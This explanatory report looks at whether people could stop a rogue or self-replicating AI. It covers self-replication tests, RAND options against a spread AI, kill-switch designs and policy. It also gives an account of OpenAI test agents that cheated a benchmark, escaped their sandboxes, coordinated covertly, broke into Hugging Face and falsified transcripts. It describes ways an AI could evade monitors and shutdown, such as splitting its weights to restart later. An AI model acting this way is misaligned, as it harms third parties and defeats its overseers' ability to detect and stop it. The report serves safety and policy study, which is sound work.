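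A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor how people use the model, ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Existing copies would keep working even if Moonshot deleted its download page.

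Many users want a model that its developer can't recall. A hospital or research group that runs its own copy can keep its data private, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Such a model isn't necessarily out of control, because each user can still turn off their own copy, and most will have no reason to let it do anything dangerous. But no single organisation can any longer stop all the copies, including those that criminals run or that end up running without an owner's knowledge.

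This matters more the closer open-weight models come to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

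The lag has not shrunk steadily. Among the major releases since 2024 that Raschka lists, the lag at launch ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Ergo. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

General scores may be a poor guide to whether an AI could survive, because survival depends heavily on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short, separate tasks. The seven-month figure came from a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would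 take a human expert about 20 hours and which GLM-5.2 did not complete. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

If a closed model proved able to survive on its own, its developer could withdraw it, and governments would have perhaps half a year to prepare before an open-weight model could do the same. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. A model that did might also be so large that few people could run it.

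### Models that copy an AI onto other machines

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models could install a working copy of an AI on another computer without human help. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4 nine months earlier. However, the researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable.

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model. The 81% therefore measures Claude's skill at installing another model, rather than at copying itself. Stealing a closed frontier model's weights from a company that guards them would be a separate and probably much harder task. The open-weight models in the study did copy themselves, with success rates of up to 33%.

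The experiment also left out most of what survival requires. Nobody was trying to find the copies, and the models didn't have to pay for anything or last for weeks. Air and colleagues describe an earlier test, RepliBench, that covered more of these skills and scored each one separately. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But an AI trying to avoid being shut down has to get every step right in sequence, and a failed attempt may alert the people looking for it.

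Despite the rapid improvement, self-replication has become less prominent in companies' safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't delay a model's release.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

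In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, if copies of a dangerous AI were already running all over the world. He assumed the AI was an imminent, catastrophic threat, so even very destructive measures might be worth considering. He examined three options: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one.

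**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a burst of electromagnetic energy, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level, enough to put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. Using a bigger warhead raises this peak only slightly. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres.

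Vermeer uses that smaller area to estimate how many explosions a global attack would take. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, the attacker would need

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

They would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next one needs to produce its pulse. The plan would work only if four things were true:

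- The pulse would disable enough of the computers. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a real attack would do without carrying one out.
- The United States had enough suitable warheads, and could deliver them to the right places.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. It would probably wreck power grids and communications that people needed to survive and to go on fighting, while the AI might recover from backups.
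- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, although the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The calculation also makes the plan look easier than it is, because it covers only a tenth of the land. Covering all of it at the same strength would take 1,500 detonations. Covering a tenth makes sense only if the defenders know roughly where the copies are, in which case they can often cut the power instead.

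**Shutting down the internet** would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and to keep its copies from coordinating. It would not destroy the copies, because one with its own weights and hardware can keep running without a connection. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

Large internet networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest operators withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to take control of nearly all of these operators simultaneously, and many are outside the country. The attempt would also fail if the AI could set up other routes through smaller networks.

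The domain name system, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, looks easier to disable, but doing so could hinder people more than an AI. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most names would still work for about a day if the root servers went down. After that, an AI could carry on using numerical addresses it had stored, while its human opponents, who rely on the names, would struggle to reach anything.

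Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still pass through satellites, national networks and the private cables of large technology companies. He thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

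Each of these methods would also cut off banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants. People would then have to find and remove the remaining copies without the internet.

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to be at least as good as the rogue AI at breaking into computers, including computers whose owners never agreed to it.

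A tool built to stop a rogue AI could become a second rogue AI. A hunter under tight human control might be too slow or too limited to win, and one with enough freedom to win might not stay under control. Builders could give digital vermin a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. The hunter's big advantage would be that its owners could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built one and he calls them highly speculative.

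He suggests that governments could use counter-AI first, then shut down the internet, and use the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. Using counter-AI before the shutdown makes sense because it needs the network to reach its targets, so an early shutdown would protect the copies it had not yet found.

The study supports the claim that nobody could stop an AI that had spread widely, but Vermeer assumed much of what supporters of that claim need to prove. In the study, the AI is already everywhere, can function without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer also left out any response that needed long negotiation with other countries. Against a less urgent threat, governments and companies could spend months removing copies, though such efforts are often incomplete. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines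 years after Microsoft had issued a fix. But it was doing little harm by then, and people had made it manageable without removing every copy.

### Measures that work locally

Most attempts to stop an AI would start with simple steps. Someone who knows where it is running can cut the power to that machine, building or district, or disconnect the affected part of a network from the rest. A cloud company can close the account that rents the servers. Owners of affected machines can wipe them and reinstall the software from clean copies. If manufacturers had built chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, refusing to renew it would be another option.

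Vermeer excluded local measures from his analysis because they lack global reach, but he says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He concludes that governments should prepare to carry out many local, regional and national responses quickly and together. All of these responses depend on knowing which machines to turn off and who is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated crisis in which the same need arose.

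Large models are harder to hide than small ones. A copy that needs dozens of linked, expensive chips can run in relatively few places, and the owner of those chips will usually want to know what they are being used for. A small model can hide almost anywhere but is less capable. As long as this trade-off holds, the AI systems that are hardest to find will also be the least able to defeat a determined search.

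The trade-off is weakening, because newer small models can match older large ones. In tests by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a slightly older one with 122 billion, though there were few runs and the software around the two models differed. If this continues, abilities that now need a cluster will later need only one machine. Defenders will have better models by then too, so the outcome depends on whether finding and removing copies gets easier as fast as hiding them does.

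### What would show that survival had become practical

A single successful copy proves little, since somebody may delete it the next day. What matters is whether new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. If each copy makes *b* new ones a day on average, and defenders remove a share *r* of all copies each day, then the number of copies, *N*, changes each day by

(*b* − *r*) × *N*.

If defenders remove 10% of copies a day, a copy lasts ten days on average and has to produce one working replacement in that time for the population to hold steady. If they remove half, it has two days. Existing experiments give some idea of the replication rate *b* on weak targets but almost no information about the removal rate *r*, because they had no defenders.

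A convincing test would therefore need a large, isolated network with ordinary security and a professional team trying to remove the model from it. The model would start with one copy and no money, and would have to find its own computing power and keep running for several weeks without human help. Survival would look practical for that model if the number of copies held steady or grew even after the team had learned what to look for. If teams regularly cleared the network within days, even when the model had a head start, that would be strong evidence against survival.

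Evidence from outside the laboratory would be even more persuasive. For example, investigators might find an AI that had run for months on computers without the owners' knowledge and had come back after a serious attempt to remove it. For the largest closed models, they would also have to show that the weights had left the company and that a copy was running on a cluster the company didn't control.

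Negative results would go out of date quickly. Claude's success rate at installing copies rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so researchers would have to repeat the test on each new generation of models, and on open-weight models before their release.

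## Whether people would notice in time and decide to act

Even an AI that could not survive a determined search will keep running if nobody searches for it. To stop it, people have to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to a particular system, decide to stop that system, do so, and confirm that nothing is still running. OpenAI went through all of these steps in July 2026, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

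### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access and intended each agent to work alone. To measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

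OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and its longer technical report gives the details. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The following sequence of events is drawn from these accounts and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

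| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes in a shared software store, then got onto the internet | A team inside OpenAI saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and restarted its tests |
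| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found working Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and an alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation |
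| 20–21 July | Lost their remaining access as OpenAI blocked the test | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and said so publicly |
| 23–29 July | None known | OpenAI shut down the whole family of research models, then found one more version still running |

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found the message board. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

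The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period, 97 gave this search as a reason, and 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

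Wijk and colleagues do not list survival among the agents' motives. Some agents even volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help the others. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems resist shutdown, but better evidence that agents can do serious damage for weeks when the people who could stop them have not understood what is happening.

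Luck may also have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

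OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. On 27 June, responders had linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board. But the leaders who handled the failure of the software store a week later did not know about the board or what it meant. They had the authority to stop the tests but saw no reason to, so they treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it and let the tests resume.

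Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing. None of them alerted anyone, although some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

Investigators also had trouble establishing what had happened. About 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report.

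Similar behaviour set off an alarm much sooner in another case. AISI reports that it accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This triggered a security alert, and no damage followed. However, that was a single model trying to enter a system that its evaluators were watching, whereas the OpenAI agents did much of their damage at another company. Detection may also become harder. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways oversight could weaken, and in December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

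### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had a system that might have caught the agents. The system, called chain-of-thought monitoring, uses a second AI to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

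That estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not act on an alert.

OpenAI therefore changed what happens after an alert. The most severe alerts now page staff who can end the experiment, whatever the hour. If those staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June responders needed a reason to stop the test.

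The technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so a pause could come about an hour after that sign. This would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to high-level access across several groups of machines. An attack that took half an hour would be over before the deadline. For such cases, OpenAI is working on tools that stop a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

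Whether people act in time depends heavily on which alerts they class as severe. The June alert concerned unusual network activity, and somebody might again class a similar one as routine. OpenAI says it will define severity levels and specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These plans were outside the scope of METR's investigation, so its findings can't show whether the plans work.

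OpenAI was also slow to confirm that the shutdown was complete. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version that was getting little use. The stopping time, from the start of harmful activity to its effective end, was about two days if one counts only the attack on Hugging Face. It was 64 days if one counts from the agents' first unauthorised internet access to the shutdown of the last known version.

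### Not knowing who is responsible

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of its own AI-based monitoring, but three days after the attack ended, the company still did not know which model was behind it. It had first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

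On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Calcalist reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also dates the companies' first discussion of OpenAI's role to around 20 July. For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not stop the agents at their source, and OpenAI, which could have, did not know it was responsible.

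A government would face the same problem with much more at stake. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran in four two-hour sessions, each with a different group of 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. They played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of the president's most senior security officials. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

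In the first of two turns, players learned of a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute, and had to advise the president. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies, armed forces and society.

Players' preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and many of the responses were incompatible. For example, retaliating against China could destroy the cooperation needed to remove a rogue AI from Chinese networks. Waiting for certainty would avoid that mistake but give the AI agents more time to spread.

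Before any such crisis, the players wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. They noted that much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, and that the government would depend on network owners for information. Many also thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario assumed the AI had already spread widely. The finding about attribution is stronger because it comes from choices the players made before they knew the cause. A two-hour game with no preparation shows what experienced people would want to know, but it gives little idea of how quickly a real government would act.

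### Reasons to leave it running

Stopping the research model was easy in one respect, because no customer depended on it. Afterwards, OpenAI also paused some training of models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold. This counts against the claim that AI companies will never slow down for safety. But OpenAI acted after a public break-in for which it was responsible, and a company with only an ambiguous warning about a profitable product would find the decision much harder.

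A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a pause costs *C*, and ignoring a real emergency costs *L*. If the alarm is real with probability *p*, pausing is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a pause costs $1 million and an emergency costs $1 billion, people should pause whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.1%. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would wait until the chance was above 1%. Competition raises the threshold further, because a company that pauses alone also loses customers or research time to its rivals. Rules that apply to every company, such as those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, could reduce this disadvantage.

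False alarms make matters worse. A company might run a million agents a day, ten of them dangerous, with a monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. In the previous example, pausing would be right for society, but the company would decide against it. Spending half an hour on each alarm would also take its staff about 500 hours a day, and they might soon start dismissing alarms without much thought.

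The easiest remedy is to stop only the suspicious agent instead of the whole product. The company loses far less that way, so it can act on weaker evidence. But this works only if the agents are acting separately. In July, hundreds of them shared what they had found, and if one had been stopped, the others could have continued its work.

Shutting down a system that people depend on can also hurt those who had nothing to do with the problem. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service turned off all its computer systems after criminals attacked them with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. Restoring everything took about four months. Managers facing such a choice will reasonably want to be sure before they act, but the problem can grow while they wait.

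### How people could lose the choice gradually

Growing dependence is one route to passive loss of control, in which no AI resists. It can arise from decisions that each make sense on their own. A hospital might let an AI system plan its staffing because the system does it better and more cheaply. The human planners retire or move to other jobs. The hospital then connects the system to its pharmacy, ambulances and suppliers, which adjust their work to fit. A rival hospital that kept a full team of human planners in reserve would have higher costs, so few would.

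Each step makes a shutdown more harmful. If an emergency would do 100 units of harm and a shutdown would do 1, managers should turn the system off when the chance of an emergency is above 1%. If a shutdown would do 50 units of harm, they should turn it off only when the chance is above 50%. Once a shutdown would do more than 100, no evidence would justify it, even though the switch still works. Managers might regret becoming so dependent on the system and still be right to leave it on.

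The evidence also becomes harder to judge, because someone who has never planned a hospital's staffing by hand would find it hard to notice that the AI is doing it badly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about institutions, the public might also lack the influence to demand a shutdown.

Organisations can make stopping an AI system less disruptive by maintaining a fallback, such as an older model, simple software with fixed rules, or trained staff who can take over. They can also shut a system down partially. For example, an AI that plans medicine orders could lose its permission to place them while staff continue to read its suggestions. After July, OpenAI similarly restricted research systems' network access and let work resume one type at a time. Managers can decide to reduce a service on much weaker evidence than they would need to stop it entirely.

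This reply is correct in principle, but it doesn't show that organisations will pay for fallbacks. A fallback looks like waste in every year without an emergency, and it deteriorates as staff forget procedures and the old system stops working with newer equipment. Governments can force organisations to maintain fallbacks, as regulators already do with backup power in many hospitals, but they first have to decide that the danger is serious enough.

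A weaker AI is also a good fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face alongside the research model, and OpenAI stopped work on both the research model and models derived from it. A company that replaced a misbehaving model with a closely related one might keep the problem. Simple software or a model from another developer would be safer in this respect, but would probably be harder to substitute at short notice.

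The argument for gradual loss of control is therefore strongest where competition is intense, human skills disappear quickly and nobody requires a fallback. It is much weaker where people regularly work without the AI. For example, regulators and airlines insist that pilots still practise flying by hand, although autopilots do most of the flying.

### Drills that would settle the question

A company could test its whole response by planting a harmless agent that behaves like a rogue one. The few people who knew about the test would record how long the rest of the staff took to notice the agent, identify it, decide to stop it, stop it and find every copy. The most informative drills would involve products that earn money and evidence that was ambiguous at first. If companies repeatedly paused such products within the time limit, even after several false alarms, that would be strong evidence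 against the fear that they won't use an off switch. If staff kept explaining the alarms away, the fear would be justified, however good the monitoring was.

Testing attribution requires a drill with several organisations. The organisers could give one company evidence of an attack, give another the logs of the agent responsible, and measure how long they took to connect the two. In July, making that connection took a week. Governments could add false clues pointing to a foreign state and see whether officials chose a response that would still make sense if the clues turned out to be wrong.

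To test how much they depend on AI, hospitals, ports and banks could turn off their AI systems on an ordinary working day and run on their fallbacks. They would have to repeat this every year or two, because the trend matters more than any single result. If service recovered more slowly each time, people would be losing the option of turning the systems off, even if no AI had ever misbehaved.

Real incidents would be better evidence than drills, but the public hears mostly about the ones that go badly wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The log should include false alarms and agents that staff stopped within minutes. Outsiders could then calculate how often companies catch dangerous behaviour early, and whether they are getting faster at it as their models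 become more capable.

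## How the means of stopping could be built in advance

An organisation that has decided to stop a dangerous AI still needs a working way to do it. Engineers can build one into the credentials an agent uses, the chips a model runs on, or the service customers use to access the model. Each option gives different people the power to stop the AI, and none works in every case.

### Cutting off an agent's credentials

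An agent can do little in other people's systems without credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. An operator who wants to be able to withdraw them quickly has to prepare before the agent starts work:

1. The operator gives the agent its own identity, so that it doesn't borrow an employee's account.
2. The agent gets no permanent passwords. When it needs a database or a payment system, it asks a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and the company's other software.
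3. The gateway checks what this agent may do and issues a digital pass that works for one purpose and soon expires.
4. To stop the agent, the operator tells the gateway to issue no more passes and to cancel the existing ones.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting other programs, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. MuleSoft says the order to halt stays in force "even if the agent tries to evade it".

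That can be true only of credentials the operator controls. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found themselves, which Hugging Face had to replace. Cutting off credentials also leaves the model running and doesn't reverse a payment the agent has made or remove a program it has started elsewhere. The business that deployed the agent holds the key. It knows best what the agent is supposed to be doing, but it also loses the most by interrupting the work.

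### Chips that run only with permission

A switch in the chips would work whatever software was running on them. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that need a valid "operating license". Nitzberg's idea of a message every minute is a strict version of the same scheme. A typical design would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a small protected circuit. The circuit can check the licensing body's digital signature but can't forge it.
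2. The licensing body sends a signed licence that names the chip and sets an expiry time.
3. The circuit checks the signature and lets the chip run until the licence expires.
4. The chip's owner requests a new licence before then.
5. If the licensing body refuses, the chip stops.

To keep running without a licence, an AI would have to steal the signing key, alter the chip or find a flaw in the circuit. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

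Designers would have to compromise on how long a licence lasts. Suppose it lasts for *T*, and each chip renews it when half of that time is left. Once the authorities decide to refuse renewal, a chip can keep running for up to *T*. If the licensing service breaks down, every chip has at least *T*/2 before it stops. With one-minute licences, the authorities could stop any chip within a minute, but a 30-second fault in the service would start shutting down data centres. With 30-day licences, engineers would have at least 15 days to repair a fault, but a rogue AI would have up to 30 days to act. Long licences would work better in combination with an ordinary stop command, which could stop the chips it reached in seconds, while expiry would stop the rest.

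The scheme can't cover chips that lack the circuit, including all those already sold. If capacity additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found, and every new chip had the circuit, the older chips would provide about 40% of AI computing capacity after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But they would still exist, and a hidden AI would need only enough of them to run on. Gaming computers that can run small models probably wouldn't be covered either.

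Whoever signs the licences, whether a manufacturer, a government or an international body, would have power over far more than one misbehaving agent. CNAS says countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Otherwise, buyers who disliked the scheme could get chips without it from a country that had not joined.

### Slowing a system down before stopping it

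A company that runs a model can do many things short of a full shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch, lists several such measures:

- throttling the system, by reducing its speed, its users' access or the computing power it gets
- disabling or restricting one capability, such as running programs
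- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Throttling a model gives people more time to investigate. OpenAI's agents spent 13 hours spreading through Hugging Face's systems. At a tenth of the speed, the same spread would have taken more than five days, if the model's speed was what limited the agents.

But a capable AI that wanted to escape might notice the slowdown and realise that people suspected it. A small first step would then give it a reason to hurry or hide, so going straight to a full stop may be safer. None of these measures affects copies on machines that the provider doesn't control. The provider and any cloud company that sells access to the model hold the key.

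Staged responses also need monitoring good enough to show which stage is appropriate. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time. An undetected attack triggers neither a slowdown nor OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

### Gruetzemacher's plan for when control is already lost

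All of this equipment works best while somebody can still reach the AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute sets out what to do once the AI is out of reach. He considers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan can help only if control is recoverable, so he wants people to prevent the impossible cases by making infrastructure harder for an AI to seize.

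Gruetzemacher then asks whether the incident is adversarial, meaning that an AI is intentionally working against human control, or accidental. An accidental incident might begin when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers modelled on the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. These circuit breakers act at once, give people time to investigate, and are easy to reset. For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that it worked.

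His three classes indicate how much damage to infrastructure people should accept in order to contain the AI:

| Class | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no disruption beyond a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need human approval |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, an international response | National emergency shutdowns of AI, splitting networks, emergency controls on computing power |
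| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and would require very high confidence that the threat was real, which he admits may not come quickly. He thinks automatic circuit breakers are generally a poor choice for these measures because a false alarm would be so destructive.

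An AI could return after being contained. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI and restarts it. Defenders therefore have to remove the threat before they restore services. Gruetzemacher would save hunter/killer AI for this step, whereas Vermeer would use it first. If defenders waited until this step, the hunter/killer AI would probably have to search each part of the network separately as people reconnected it.

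The plan depends heavily on telling an accident from an attack, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. The OpenAI agents show how hard it could be to tell the two apart. Nobody had designed them to coordinate, which suggests an accident, yet some falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer. OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July and restarted the tests, in effect resetting a circuit breaker, and within days the agents had a new message board. It is therefore safer to treat an unclear incident as an attack until investigators have ruled that out, at least while the measures cause little disruption.

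Gruetzemacher's advice on resilience avoids this difficulty because it applies to both kinds of incident. He suggests manually operated switches at power stations, and hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act. An AI could not hack its way past a well-designed physical barrier, though it might persuade the person guarding it. He also wants secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

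### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments have some power to stop AI without any of this equipment. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In October 2026, Lawfare, a national security law publication, reviewed the episode and the government's other dealings with AI companies, and concluded that the United States now had, in practice, a licensing system for AI models.

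NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for businesses, says government officials worried that Mythos could help the wrong people find and exploit security flaws. The guide says such an order is easy to carry out because nearly all AI runs in data centres, so a provider can disconnect its users. A provider can turn off a copy on a customer's own machine only if it has remote access to that machine and the customer hasn't disabled the switch.

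The withdrawal is good evidence that a government can make a company stop selling a profitable model, even before a disaster. This weakens the argument that commercial pressure will always keep AI running. The withdrawal does not show whether people could stop an AI that resists shutdown or has spread, because Anthropic still controlled both models and only had to end access to them.

Other countries had little say in the order. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* describes it as a block on foreign access and reports that Britain spent days asking Washington for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of Britain getting one.

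### The AI Kill Switch Act

American export law regulates what leaves the country, so it is an odd way to turn off an AI. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), called the law's use in June awkward. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

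The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. And together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

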